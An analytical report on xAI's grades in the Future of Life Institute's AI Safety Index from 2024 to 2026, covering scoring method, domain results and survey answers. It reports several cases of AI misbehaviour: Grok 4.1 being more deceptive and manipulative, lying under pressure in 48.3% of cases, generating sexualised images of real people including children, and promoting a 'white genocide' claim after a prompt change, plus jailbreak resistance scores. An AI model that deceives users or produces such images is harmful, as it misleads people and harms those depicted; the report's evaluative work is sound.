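# xAI's grades in the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index, 2024 to 2026

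## How the index works, and xAI's D- in December 2024

xAI is an American artificial intelligence company that Elon Musk founded in 2023. Its main product is Grok, a chatbot that runs on a series of language models of the same name and is available on Musk's social network X. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) is a nonprofit, founded in 2014, that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI. Hardin (2024), in *AI Safety Index Released*, FLI's press release for the first edition, gives its aim as steering powerful technologies "away from extreme large-scale risks". The AI Safety Index is FLI's periodic report card on the safety practices of leading AI companies, with grades from a panel of outside experts. Four editions had appeared by July 2026, and xAI's overall grade went from a D- in the first to an F in the fourth.

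Musk has ties to the Future of Life Institute (FLI), which organises the grading. In January 2015 he gave FLI $10 million for research on keeping AI beneficial, and FLI has listed him among its outside advisers. In March 2023 he signed its open letter asking AI laboratories to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. He announced xAI that July. If these ties bias xAI's grades at all, they should raise them. In the full report on the first edition, *FLI AI Safety Index 2024* (2024), FLI's staff entered Musk's signature on the pause letter as evidence that xAI's leadership speaks openly about catastrophic risk. xAI thus earned credit for its owner's support of FLI's own campaign. However, that entry bears on only one of six domains, and the outside panellists set the grades.

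### From evidence to grade

FLI's staff begin with indicators, narrow questions on which they can collect comparable evidence, such as whether a company pays outsiders who find flaws in its models. They search company policies, research papers, benchmark results and press reports, and add each company's answers to a questionnaire called the company survey. They compile this evidence into grading sheets, tables that compare the companies on every indicator. The panellists read the sheets and give each company a letter grade for each domain, usually with a short reason. Indicators have no fixed weights, so one panellist may treat missing tests for biological weapons as decisive while another looks first for outside audits.

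The letters follow the American grade-point scale, where an A+ counts as 4.3, an A as 4.0, an A- as 3.7, a B+ as 3.3, and so on down to 0 for an F. FLI averages the panellists' grades within each domain, then averages the six domain scores with equal weight. It evidently rounds down when converting a score back into a letter, since a 2.67 appears as a C+ (2.3) although it is much closer to a B- (2.7). Each domain's rubric sets absolute standards, so in principle every company could get an A, or an F.

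Risk assessment, the first of the six domains, covers the tests a company runs on its current models, especially dangerous-capability evaluations, which check whether a model can give serious help with things like biological weapons or cyberattacks. Current harms covers how the company's products perform on safety benchmarks, how well they resist jailbreaks (prompts that get a model past its safeguards), privacy, and the marking of AI-made content. For safety frameworks, the panel judges a company's published policy on which risks it tests for, which results count as too dangerous, and what it does in response. A threshold is the test result or capability level at which the policy calls for action. Existential safety covers how prepared a company is to control AI that matches or exceeds human abilities. Governance and accountability covers whether a company's ownership, board and internal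 rules let it put safety before profit. It includes the company's whistleblowing policy, which covers how staff can report safety concerns and how the company protects them. Information sharing, called "Transparency & Communication" in the first edition, covers what a company tells the public and governments, including its leaders' statements on risk and regulation and its model cards (also called system cards), which report a model's tests, limits and safeguards. Later editions also consider whether the company publishes its system prompt, the standing instructions it gives a deployed model before users write to it.

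### What the method cannot settle

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) works mostly from public documents, and companies decide what to publish. FLI's *AI Safety Index* (2025), the report on the second edition, concedes that this makes poor transparency difficult to distinguish from poor implementation. A company that tests carefully but doesn't publish the results can get the same grade as a company that doesn't test. FLI also wrote that it cannot independently verify companies' claims and must assume that official reports are truthful, so a company that overstates its safety work can get a higher grade than it deserves. The *AI Safety Index* (2026) repeats both admissions. They apply equally to the 2024 edition, whose report discusses its own weaknesses much more briefly.

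The survey fills some of the gaps in what companies disclose, but only for companies that answer it, and their answers are self-reported. FLI keeps the individual grades confidential, so readers cannot tell from an average how much the panellists agreed. A score of 1.0 could mean that five panellists all gave a D or that a panel was split between Cs and Fs.

Another objection concerns the people on the panel. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*, an article on the fourth edition, notes that FLI has long advocated aggressive action against catastrophic AI risk and that its panel includes prominent researchers with similarly strong concerns. The article names Stuart Russell of Berkeley, David Krueger of the University of Montreal and Tegan Maharaj of HEC Montréal, who all also graded the first edition. FLI's web page for that edition, *AI Safety Index*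 (2024), says that FLI looked to academia rather than industry for panellists to reduce potential conflicts of interest, and its later reports cite the panellists' expertise and "absence of conflicts of interest".

This addresses panellists' financial interests but not their opinions. A professor with no stake in any AI company can still think the whole industry reckless. According to the Future of Life Institute, Krueger initiated the Center for AI Safety's public statement on AI risk, and the 2024 grading sheets list which company leaders signed it. The rubrics reflect similar concerns. An A in existential safety requires "strong quantitative guarantees" against catastrophe from superintelligent AI, and Russell said when the first edition was released that current technology may never be able to support such guarantees. Low grades for every company are unsurprising under these standards,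 and the absolute level of a grade is the least reliable part of the result. The ranking of the companies is more reliable, but panellists' opinions can affect it too. Those who worry about extinction will tend to favour companies whose leaders say they share that worry, which probably helped xAI in December 2024.

### The first edition

FLI published the first edition on 11 December 2024. It covered six companies and 42 indicators, using evidence collected between 14 May and 27 November. The xAI model evaluated was Grok-2. The panel had seven members: Russell, Krueger, Maharaj, the Turing Award winner Yoshua Bengio, Atoosa Kasirzadeh of Carnegie Mellon, Jessica Newman of Berkeley, and Sneha Revanur, who founded a youth organisation that advocates AI regulation. At least four of them graded each domain. FLI has since changed some of the indicators and panellists.

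| Domain | Anthropic | Google DeepMind | OpenAI | Zhipu AI | xAI | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | C+ (2.67) | C (2.10) | C (2.10) | D+ (1.55) | F (0) | D+ (1.50) |
| Current harms | B- (2.83) | C+ (2.50) | D+ (1.68) | D+ (1.50) | D (1.00) | D (1.18) |
| Safety frameworks | D+ (1.67) | D- (0.80) | D- (0.90) | F (0.35) | F (0.35) | F (0.35) |
| Existential safety | D+ (1.57) | D (1.10) | D- (0.93) | F (0) | F (0.35) | F (0.17) |
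| Governance and accountability | C+ (2.42) | D+ (1.68) | D+ (1.43) | D (1.18) | F (0.57) | D- (0.80) |
| Information sharing | D+ (1.63) | D (1.13) | D- (0.88) | C (2.17) | C (2.23) | F (0) |
| **Overall** | **C (2.13)** | **D+ (1.55)** | **D+ (1.32)** | **D (1.11)** | **D- (0.75)** | **F (0.65)** |

xAI came fifth, behind the Chinese company Zhipu AI and ahead of Meta. Its six domain scores add up to 4.50, and a sixth of that is 0.75, which is 0.05 above the line between a D- and an F.

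The zero in risk assessment must mean that every panellist who graded the domain gave xAI an F. The report's explanation is that xAI "failed to publish any substantive pre-deployment evaluations", which put it well below the industry's standards. The grading sheet has a "No" for Grok-2 under all five listed dangers: cyberattacks, biological risks, autonomy, scheming and persuasion. Even Meta, which finished last overall, had tested its model for the first two.

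The F very probably reflects work that xAI had not done, not just work it had not disclosed. In the survey, xAI said that it did not conduct comprehensive risk assessments before training and that it had consulted no leading experts on any of six types of risk, including biological and chemical weapons. A company has little reason to invent such failings. However, xAI also named two data companies, Surge and Scale, as outside partners in testing for dangerous capabilities before release. FLI copied this answer into the grading sheet, but the panel gave xAI no credit for it because no results had been published.

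When asked whether it tested models during training for early signs of catastrophic capabilities, xAI replied that the question did not apply "since the models are not frontier", meaning not among the most capable. This claim had some support on Chatbot Arena, a ranking based on users' votes, where Grok-2 scored 1248 against 1300 for OpenAI's o1-preview, and only Zhipu's model scored lower among the six. FLI had considered adding a third of a point for smaller or less advanced companies but decided against it to keep the grading simple. The addition would have given xAI 1.08, a D.

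xAI had the lowest score of the six companies in current harms, and the benchmarks hardly explain why. Only one of the four benchmarks listed, TrustLLM, had results for Grok-2, and its average of 0.721 was almost the same as the 0.722 of OpenAI's o1-preview. Grok-2 scored highest of the six models on fairness (0.890) and lowest on truthfulness (0.473). The rest of the evidence was worse for xAI, which put no watermarks on Grok's output and trained on users' conversations by default, a practice the panel criticised in several companies. The report also calls xAI's reported use of gas turbines to power a data centre "particularly concerning" from a sustainability standpoint, which is a fair complaint about the company but has little to do with whether Grok is safe to use.

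The F in safety frameworks is easier to explain, since xAI had no framework. All six companies had promised at the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024 to write one before the next summit, in Paris in 2025, and by December only Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published theirs. xAI said in the survey that its own was on the way. It also said it had already chosen the thresholds beyond which it would restrict access to a model, which were the skill of an expert virologist and the ability to carry out cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. FLI's rubric allows a D for a framework still in development. By that standard, the panel was rather severe in giving xAI, Meta and Zhipu 0.35 each before the deadline.

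For existential safety, xAI referred FLI to the blog post that introduced Grok. The panel found neither a plan for nor technical research on the risks of AI at or above human level. xAI had only Musk's view that a "maximally curious" and "maximally truth-seeking" AI would favour humanity because humans are interesting. Panellists conceded that giving many people access to such an AI might reduce the danger of concentrated power. In its survey answers, xAI said that it did not publish research and, on whether it had a safety team, wrote "Not yet but interviews starting".

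On governance, the panel noted that xAI was formally a public benefit corporation, a company whose charter names a social purpose beside profit, but had been far less active than its competitors. It had no internal body to review critical decisions about releasing models and no anonymous channel for staff to raise concerns about risk, and it had reported no substantial risk assessments. Musk was the sole director. When FLI asked about a review body, the answer was "Not E's style", where "E" presumably meant Elon. When it asked about an internal audit team, xAI's safety adviser Dan Hendrycks, who signed as "Dan", wrote that he would "look around and go to various random meetings". The grading sheet recorded his attendance at meetings as the company's internal review.

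xAI did better in information sharing, where it had the highest score of any company. The panel commended it for supporting SB 1047, a California bill on the safety of the largest AI models. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had lobbied against the bill. The panel also gave xAI credit for Musk's long record of public warnings and for two co-founders' signatures on the Center for AI Safety's statement, but it singled out the company's silence on risk assessments as a gap.

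Part of the lead may come from a penalty on the other companies. FLI deducted marks from companies that did not engage with the survey, and only xAI and Zhipu, the two highest scorers in this domain, had filled it in. FLI describes the deduction as "one grade step" in the main text and "one grade point" in the grading sheet. If it was a full point and Anthropic received it for sending links instead of answers, Anthropic would otherwise have scored 2.63 instead of 1.63, ahead of xAI's 2.23.

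This domain supplied almost half of xAI's total. Across the other five domains, xAI averaged 0.45 and Meta 0.80, so the D- that put xAI above Meta depended on Musk's public positions and a completed questionnaire. xAI ranked last or nearly last in the domains closest to what a company does with its models.

Some striking survey answers had little effect on the grades because no indicator corresponded to them. xAI reported that in February 2024 it had nobody working full-time on cybersecurity for its advanced models. It had not made any of five basic security measures, including multifactor login and regular training, compulsory for all staff, and it did not monitor use of its models in order to ban people who abused them. It also answered "No" when asked whether individuals could use its systems to make deepfakes of a specific person. None of the 42 indicators dealt with deepfakes, and FLI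 published the answer unchanged.

The companies' survey answers are in Appendix C of the report, and the blank questionnaire is in Appendix B. FLI does not describe a separate round in which companies could respond to their grades. Each part of the survey ended with a comment box, and in the governance one, xAI said it would write up whistleblower protections "soon".

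## July 2025: a D, with nothing to grade in risk assessment

The Future of Life Institute published the second edition on 17 July 2025. It added the Chinese developer DeepSeek to the six companies from 2024 and cut the indicators from 42 to 33. FLI's staff collected evidence from 24 March to 24 June, and six panellists then graded the companies until 9 July. Five of them had also graded companies for the first edition, and Dylan Hadfield-Menell of MIT replaced Yoshua Bengio. The xAI model under review was Grok 3.

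| Domain | xAI | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Meta | Zhipu AI | DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | F (0) | C+ (2.5) | C (2.2) | C- (1.8) | D (1.0) | F (0.35) | F (0) |
| Current harms | D+ (1.5) | B- (2.8) | B (3.0) | C+ (2.5) | D+ (1.65) | D (1.0) | D- (0.85) |
| Safety frameworks | D+ (1.5) | C (2.15) | C (2.0) | D+ (1.5) | D+ (1.5) | F (0) | F (0) |
| Existential safety | F (0.23) | D (1.0) | F (0.67) | D- (0.77) | F (0.33) | F (0) | F (0) |
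| Governance and accountability | C- (1.85) | A- (3.7) | C- (1.7) | D (1.0) | D- (0.85) | D+ (1.35) | D+ (1.35) |
| Information sharing | C+ (2.3) | A- (3.7) | B (3.0) | B (3.0) | D (1.0) | D (1.0) | F (0) |
| **Overall** | **D (1.23)** | **C+ (2.64)** | **C (2.10)** | **C- (1.76)** | **D (1.06)** | **F (0.62)** | **F (0.37)** |

xAI rose from 0.75 to 1.23 and from fifth place to fourth. This is weaker evidence of improvement than it looks. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta also rose, by 0.48 on average, which is exactly what xAI gained, so the new indicators and the change in the panel may account for some of it. xAI moved up a place by overtaking Zhipu, whose score fell from 1.11 to 0.62. More than four-fifths of xAI's gain came from two domains, safety frameworks and governance.

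### Risk assessment

As in 2024, every panellist who graded risk assessment gave xAI an F. FLI's staff found no model card for Grok 3, while Anthropic's card for Claude 4 was 122 pages long. They also found no safety results in the post announcing Grok 3, no trials with human participants, no testing by outsiders before release and no payments to people who report flaws in the model's behaviour. They entered "None" for xAI under all four kinds of dangerous capability: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, automating AI research, and scheming, where a model hides that it is pursuing goals of its own.

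Even limited disclosure could earn a better grade. Meta got a D in risk assessment largely for about a page on Llama 4, in which it reported testing for weapons and cyberattack risks but gave no numbers and few details. The same grade in that category would have raised xAI's overall score to 1.40, a D+.

xAI was one of three companies that answered the survey, with OpenAI and Zhipu, and its answers help to show whether it had skipped the tests or just not published them. It said that it had commissioned no independent organisation to test Grok 3 for dangerous capabilities before release. It also hadn't tried training the model further on dangerous tasks, which is a way of finding out what a malicious user could get from it with some effort. (OpenAI hadn't done this either.)

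It is less clear what xAI's own staff did. When FLI asked whether the released model was the same version that had gone through the final round of safety evaluations, xAI ticked "Yes", which implies that there was such a round. That answer is weak evidence, though, and xAI published no results for the panel to grade.

### The draft safety framework

xAI's grade for safety frameworks rose from an F to a D+ because it now had something to show, an eight-page draft from February 2025. The draft deals with two dangers, malicious use and loss of control. On malicious use, xAI (2025) concentrated on requests that carry a real risk of more than one hundred deaths or over $1 billion in damage, from weapons of mass destruction or cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. It listed six benchmarks and a threshold for each. On the Virology Capabilities Test, which asks about practical laboratory work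 with viruses, the example threshold was 15%. Expert virologists average 22.1% on it, and the best language models scored 35.4% in January 2025.

These limits are scores that Grok must stay under with its safeguards already in place, whereas the usual thresholds call for more safeguards once a model becomes capable enough. A model that refuses to discuss viruses can meet a limit as strict as 15% even if a determined user could get around the refusals, so the limits mean little unless testers first try hard to break the safeguards. xAI promised such attempts by its own staff and by outsiders, but it set no threshold for their results.

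None of the numbers was binding, because xAI wrote each threshold as "X%" with an example in brackets and left the actual figure to a later version. The draft applied only to "future models not currently in development", so it did not cover Grok 3. xAI admitted that its plans for loss of control were "not yet fully developed", and its example threshold for honesty would pass a model that lied under pressure almost half the time. Under the draft, xAI could also release a model that failed a benchmark if the expected benefits outweighed the risks. xAI planned an update within three months, but the next version, xAI (2025), is dated 20 August, six months after the draft.

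The panel's evidence for this domain was an analysis by SaferAI, a nonprofit that rates companies' risk management. SaferAI gave the draft 19%, the lowest score of the five published frameworks. Anthropic's scored highest, at 36%. The draft did best on risk tolerance, which means stating how much harm a company is willing to accept and at what likelihood. It scored 57%, and no other company got more than 24%. It scored 1% on risk modelling, which means tracing how a model could cause harm. The panellists gave xAI 1.5, the same as Google DeepMind and Meta, whose frameworks SaferAI had scored at 22% and 26%. That seems slightly generous to xAI.

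Some of the credit SaferAI gave xAI also conflicts with what xAI told FLI. SaferAI looked only at the framework documents and gave xAI 75% for a strong "speak-up culture", presumably because xAI had promised in the draft that employees could report breaches of the framework anonymously, with protection from retaliation. But in its survey answers, xAI said that its whistleblowing policy did not provide for anonymous reports. It also did not tick breaches of the safety framework as a concern that the policy explicitly covers.

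xAI described its framework in the survey as published, with "implementation in progress". Zhipu ticked the same box, and the Future of Life Institute found that Zhipu had no framework at all.

### Current harms and existential safety

xAI got a D+ for current harms, half a point more than in 2024, although Grok 3 did badly on two of the main benchmarks. On HELM Safety, a set of five tests from Stanford, it scored 0.86 out of 1, the lowest of six models. OpenAI's o3 scored 0.98. Most of the gap came from HarmBench, which measures resistance to jailbreaks, where Grok 3 scored 0.45 and o3 again 0.98. Grok 3 was also last on AIR-Bench, a Stanford benchmark of 5,694 tests built on requests that a model ought to refuse. It refused about half of them (0.51), and o3 refused most (0.85).

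Grok 3 did better on other measures. It scored 0.61 on TrustLLM, in the middle of a field that ranged only from 0.60 to 0.64. In a public contest to make AI agents misbehave, attackers succeeded in 4.14% of their chats with Grok 3, compared with 2.46% for o3 and 5.90% for Meta's Llama 4 Maverick. xAI still did not watermark Grok's output and still trained on users' conversations by default.

DeepSeek's R1 did slightly better than Grok 3 on both Stanford benchmarks but got a lower grade. One reason is that DeepSeek had released R1's weights, the numbers that make up the model, so anyone can remove its safeguards with further training. xAI kept Grok 3's weights private. The other reason is probably that researchers from Cisco and the University of Pennsylvania tried to jailbreak R1 with 50 harmful prompts and succeeded with every one. They didn't test Grok, which may well have helped xAI, given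 Grok's HarmBench score.

In existential safety, xAI's score fell from 0.35 to 0.23. FLI found no strategy beyond the draft framework and no plan for controlling misaligned models inside the company. When FLI asked whether xAI had a plan to keep human-level AI controllable, safe and beneficial, xAI answered "No, but we're working on it". FLI also found no published xAI research on extreme risks, while it counted 32 relevant publications from Anthropic, 28 from Google DeepMind, 12 from OpenAI and 6 from Meta. xAI's adviser Dan Hendrycks publishes safety research, but not formally for xAI.

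xAI did now have safety staff. In 2024 it had only been starting interviews. By June 2025 it reported three people who combined long-term research with work on jailbreaks and safety filters, and one more on product safety. That is very few for a company training models of this size, but it is not clear that a larger team would have changed the grade. OpenAI, with several safety teams, also got an F, and Anthropic's D was the best grade that any company received.

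### Governance

xAI's C- was the second-highest grade in governance, ahead of OpenAI and far behind Anthropic. Its score had more than tripled since 2024, from 0.57 to 1.85, and little in the company's structure explains this. xAI had already been a public benefit corporation in 2024. Its registered purpose, "to advance human scientific discovery and deepen understanding of the universe", doesn't mention safety, and the panel noted that xAI had yet to show how its legal form led to meaningful safety governance.

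Lobbying mattered more. The panel gave it significant weight and marked down OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta for opposing safety laws, including California's SB 1047. In an August 2024 post on X, Musk had called the bill a tough call but wrote that the state "should probably pass" it and that he had advocated AI regulation for over 20 years. FLI found no public position from xAI on the European Union's AI Act or on proposals to override American states' AI laws, so its owner's post was xAI's whole record on the indicator. In 2024, the panel had already credited xAI for supporting SB 1047, but under information sharing. FLI has since moved lobbying to governance, which probably explains part of the jump.

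The survey probably explains another part. In 2024, xAI had said it would write up whistleblower protections "soon", and by June 2025 it had a policy. xAI kept the text private because the policy "only applies to xAI employees", but answered all of FLI's questions about it. FLI gives zero points for any feature it has no information on, so without these answers the policy would have scored close to zero. It scored 2.32 out of 10, slightly below Anthropic and Meta (both 2.44) and further below OpenAI (3.56).

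The policy protects people who report in good faith and covers reports of misleading statements to regulators or the public about AI capabilities. xAI also said that none of its agreements with staff contained clauses that could deter them from disclosing safety concerns. However, the human resources department oversees the system, and management must approve investigations before they start, which is a serious weakness if the complaint is about management. The policy protects only current employees and sets no deadlines for responding to a report.

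FLI found no whistleblowing cases at xAI, while the panel criticised Google DeepMind and Meta for past retaliation against employees. xAI was only two years old, so its lack of cases is weaker evidence of good practice than it would be at an older company.

### Information sharing

xAI had led this domain in 2024. Its score barely changed in 2025, but Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all overtook it. The main new credit was for publishing Grok's system prompts, which among the companies with proprietary models only Anthropic also did.

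xAI published them after two embarrassing incidents. In February 2025, according to the Future of Life Institute, a change to the system prompt made Grok briefly censor answers about Musk and Donald Trump spreading disinformation. (FLI's grading sheet puts this in 2024, but the news report it cites is from February 2025.) In May, after another change, Grok began to bring up "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations and told users that its creators had instructed it to accept the claim as real. xAI blamed both incidents on unauthorised changes by an employee and quickly reversed them. After the second, it apologised, put the prompts on the code-sharing site GitHub and promised to keep them up to date.

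Publishing the prompt helps because outsiders can now read the instructions and notice changes. It doesn't prove that the published prompt is the one in use, and FLI's description of best practice includes verifying this. If xAI's explanation is right, an employee could alter a product with a very large audience without approval, and xAI still hadn't prevented this three months after the first incident. This is a failure of internal control, but FLI recorded it only under prompt transparency, where the remedy earned xAI credit. The quick reversals fit xAI's survey answer that it could return a model to an earlier version worldwide within 12 hours and had tested this in the past year. xAI did not claim to have a written emergency plan or to have held a drill.

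xAI also got credit for answering the survey, and FLI again listed Musk's warnings, including his 2024 estimate of a "10-20% chance" that AI "goes bad". The company itself published nothing on extreme risks. It had no detailed specification of how Grok should behave and no written policy of notifying authorities if a model proved too dangerous to release. It and Meta were the only companies based in G7 countries that had not reported on their risk management through the G7's voluntary scheme, the Hiroshima AI Process.

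### FLI's recommendations

The Future of Life Institute recommended that xAI do more risk assessment and report the results in its model cards, bring its draft framework up to the standard of Anthropic's and OpenAI's, and publish its whistleblowing policy in full, as OpenAI had done. The institute thought companies could follow such advice with "relatively modest effort". Only the last recommendation could be met just by publishing something xAI already had.

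## July 2026: an F, and no answer to the survey

The Future of Life Institute published the fourth edition on 7 July 2026, using evidence its staff collected up to 3 June. It graded nine companies on 37 indicators. The French developer Mistral was new, the Chinese company Alibaba Cloud had joined in the third edition, of December 2025, and Zhipu appeared as Z.ai. In the third edition xAI had received another D, with a score of 1.17. Its score now fell to 0.65, and three companies overtook it.

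| Edition | xAI's grade | Score | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | D- | 0.75 | 5th of 6 |
| July 2025 | D | 1.23 | 4th of 7 |
| December 2025 | D | 1.17 | 4th of 8 |
| July 2026 | F | 0.65 | 7th of 9 |

xAI missed a D- by only 0.05. One step more in a single domain, such as a D instead of a D- in risk assessment, would have brought it to 0.70. FLI's rounding is also inconsistent, since OpenAI's 2.28 appears as a C in the table of grades and as a C+ in the text. Rounded to the nearest letter, as that C+ implies, xAI's 0.65 would be a D-. The loss of almost half its score and three places is harder to explain away.

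| Domain | xAI | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Meta | Z.ai (Zhipu) | Alibaba Cloud | DeepSeek | Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | D- | C+ | C+ | C+ | D+ | F | F | F | F |
| Current harms | F | B- | C | C | D- | C- | C- | D- | F |
| Safety frameworks | D | B- | C+ | C | C- | D- | D- | F | F |
| Existential safety | F | D+ | D+ | D | F | F | F | F | F |
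| Governance and accountability | F | B | C | C- | D+ | F | D- | F | F |
| Information sharing | D | B+ | B- | B- | D+ | D | D | D- | D- |
| **Overall** | **F (0.65)** | **C+ (2.66)** | **C (2.28)** | **C (2.01)** | **D+ (1.32)** | **D- (0.88)** | **D- (0.87)** | **F (0.47)** | **F (0.33)** |

Each of the three leaders scored more than three times as high as xAI. Meta is the more useful comparison, because it had been behind xAI in December and rose from sixth place to fourth. In April 2026 Meta published a new safety framework, which adds loss of control as a risk and names an executive who approves releases. It tested its Muse Spark model for biological, chemical and cyber risks and for loss of control, used outside testers, and answered the survey. Meta rose despite a $375 million verdict against it in New Mexico, where a jury found it had misled consumers about safety and endangered children.

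The Future of Life Institute's web page for the edition lists recent progress by six of the companies, but none by xAI, DeepSeek or Mistral.

### Missing tests and thresholds without an owner

The D- in risk assessment was still better than the unanimous F of July 2025, because reviewers now had a model card to grade, dated November 2025 and covering Grok 4.1. xAI had tested what the model knew about dangerous biology and chemistry, including whether it could find mistakes in failed laboratory experiments, and had run two cybersecurity benchmarks. It reported that Grok was about as good at cyberattacks as other leading models but much worse than human experts.

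One panellist nevertheless saw "gaping holes". xAI had published nothing on whether Grok could do AI research, which matters because a model that speeds up AI development could leave its developers less time to make the next one safe. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all reported tests for this. The panel also criticised xAI's elicitation, meaning the effort testers make to bring out everything a model can do. xAI reported testing versions of Grok without safeguards, but did not report using the extra computing time or specialised software tools that its main competitors used. It named no outside testers, and it offered payments for reports of ordinary security bugs but not of flaws in the model's behaviour.

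Some of the panel's criticism drew on xAI's own disclosure in the card that Grok 4.1 was more deceptive and manipulative than its predecessor. One panellist cited the model's "concerning propensities". According to the Future of Life Institute, no company, xAI included, had run trials with human participants on the model under review or commissioned an independent review of its safety evaluations.

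For safety frameworks, the panel assessed the version dated August 2025, which had followed xAI's draft. It credited xAI with "some useful threat modeling" but found no defined decision-maker and no advisory, audit or oversight body, so it called xAI's thresholds "effectively non-binding". This objection is serious because a threshold does little if nobody has to act when a model crosses it. xAI had also kept the option of releasing a model whose expected benefits outweighed the risks. The panel also criticised OpenAI for letting its leaders override their safety advisers, but a board committee there can reverse the leaders' decisions.

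### The sexualised images

The F in current harms followed a scandal in January 2026 over sexualised images that Grok made of real people, including minors. FLI's staff cited a Bloomberg report that Grok had produced about 6,700 sexually suggestive or "nudifying" images an hour on X over a 24-hour period. Researchers estimated that Grok had made about 3 million sexualised images in less than two weeks, including around 23,000 of children. That is roughly 9,000 an hour or more, which is reasonably consistent with the figure Bloomberg reported.

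On 4 January, xAI responded by warning users that anyone who made illegal content with Grok would face the same consequences as if they had uploaded it. On 15 January, it said it had stopped the Grok account on X from editing pictures of real people to put them in revealing clothing. The Guardian then found that the separate Grok app still made such images and that people could post them on X. In March, three teenagers filed a class action alleging that xAI's image generator had used photographs of them to produce child sexual abuse material.

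In 2024, none of FLI's indicators covered xAI's assurance about deepfakes of specific people. FLI has now added an indicator for major safety incidents and companies' responses to them, so the images counted directly against xAI. FLI's staff still found no watermarks on Grok's text or images.

Grok's benchmark results would not by themselves justify an F. Grok 4.3 scored 0.87 on HELM Safety and 0.77 on AIR-Bench, the two Stanford benchmarks. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro had the same scores, and Google got a C. The HELM comparison also favors Gemini, whose average matches its individual results only if a zero on the test for social bias is left out. Without that test, Grok would average 0.94 and Gemini 0.87. Grok had also become much harder to jailbreak, with a HarmBench score of 0.91, up from 0.45 for Grok 3.

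However, these benchmarks test a language model's answers to text, not an image generator. Grok's weakest area on AIR-Bench was content safety, which includes child sexual abuse material. It scored 0.70 there, lower than every other model with results except Mistral's.

Grok's results were also mixed on the Center for AI Safety's collection of six tests. It had the third-best average, behind Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, and did the least wanton harm in text adventure games. But it lied under pressure in 48.3% of cases, compared with 9.9% for GPT-5.5, and did badly when tested with attempts to hijack AI agents. Dan Hendrycks, who worked on the collection, has a conflict of interest because he has advised xAI on safety, although Grok's results on the Stanford benchmarks were respectable too.

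A panel that gives real harm more weight than benchmark scores has good reason to fail xAI. It is harder to explain why OpenAI and Google each got a C while facing lawsuits over users' deaths. One difference is that those suits depend on disputed claims about what caused a death, whereas Grok made the images, in very large numbers, and xAI first responded by blaming users.

### Military work

The second new indicator covers military uses of AI. xAI had pursued government and defence work from early on, so, unlike Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta, it had no earlier ban to reverse. In July 2025, it won a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million, as did Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. In December, the Pentagon chose Grok for a set of AI tools available to about 3 million military and civilian staff. xAI also offered live data from X and promised to supply models for classified work.

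Senator Elizabeth Warren wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth in March 2026 to ask about xAI's access to classified networks. She cited Grok's antisemitic output, its advice on committing murders and terrorist attacks, and the sexual images of children. A Pentagon official said the department had onboarded Grok but was not yet using it.

In the results chapter, FLI wrongly wrote that xAI was committed to deploying military AI "without ideological constraints". Its own grading sheet attributes those words to Hegseth. The mistake probably made little difference to the grade, since FLI reported that the panel explicitly weighed military work only for Anthropic. In its public statements, xAI does emphasise what Grok can do for soldiers and says little about limits, while Anthropic refused to allow mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons.

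### The unanswered survey

FLI sent its 35 questions to the companies on 20 April. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai replied. xAI did not, although it had answered the survey for every earlier edition of the index. In 2024, xAI and Zhipu were the only companies to complete it.

The effect is clearest in existential safety, where xAI again got an F. FLI recommended that it "build a substantial safety team" because it found no evidence of a meaningful one. In July 2025, xAI had reported four people working on safety, but only in its survey answers. Much of what FLI recorded about other companies' safety teams in 2026 also came from the survey. xAI may have had a larger team in 2026, or none.

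The rest of the evidence in this domain doesn't depend on the survey. FLI's staff found no xAI strategy for keeping highly capable AI under control and no public plan for monitoring the models it uses internally. They also counted no publications by xAI on extreme risks since 2023, compared with 46 from Anthropic, 40 from Google DeepMind, 28 from OpenAI and 9 from Meta. Meta and Z.ai answered the survey and also got an F, so answering it probably wouldn't have raised xAI's grade.

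The governance grade depends much more on the survey. Three of the four governance indicators concern whistleblowing, and xAI had never published its whistleblowing policy, only described it to FLI. FLI wrote that the assessment of lower-ranked companies "turned largely on absence of evidence", which is a poor guide to the protections xAI's employees actually have. A California law, SB 53, requires large AI developers to give staff an anonymous channel for reporting catastrophic risks. If xAI complies, its protections for anonymous reporting should be better than in July 2025, when its policy did not provide for it.

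Answering the survey was one of the ten indicators in information sharing, but the panel had other reasons for the D. xAI had published some system prompts but no specification of how Grok should behave. The company was also "largely silent on most policy questions", apart from Musk's personal support for SB 1047. The panel saw a gap between Musk's public warnings and the company's statements and actions. In 2024, it had counted both those warnings and his support for the bill in xAI's favour. By July 2026, Musk's post backing the bill was almost two years old, and it was reasonable to expect the company to have said something since.

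### Why the grade fell

Compared with July 2025, when xAI had answered the survey, its letter grades fell furthest in governance and information sharing. FLI published only letter grades for the domains in 2026, but each letter limits the range of possible scores, which allows a rough comparison with the scores of the year before.

An F means a score below 0.7, and a D means at least 1.0 but less than 1.3. xAI's governance score therefore fell over the year from 1.85 to below 0.7, and its information sharing score from 2.3 to below 1.3. Together, these declines took at least 0.36 off its overall score, which fell by 0.58. Its current harms score fell from 1.5 to below 0.7, which took off another 0.13 to 0.25. A small loss in safety frameworks and a gain in risk assessment roughly account for the rest.

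If xAI had kept its July 2025 scores in governance and information sharing, it would have scored between 1.0 and 1.2 overall, a D, and finished fifth. The missing survey could plausibly explain at most that difference, and it probably explains less, because the panel also objected to xAI's silence on policy. Z.ai answered the survey and still got an F in governance, lower than the D- given to Alibaba, which didn't answer. The five companies that answered took the top five places, but the top three also publish far more than xAI.

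The images explain the change in rank better than xAI's failure to answer the survey does. Current harms was the only domain in which Z.ai got a higher letter grade than xAI, and it was where Alibaba had its largest lead over xAI. xAI did better than both companies in risk assessment and safety frameworks. If Grok had not produced the images, xAI might well have stayed ahead of both, even without answering the survey.

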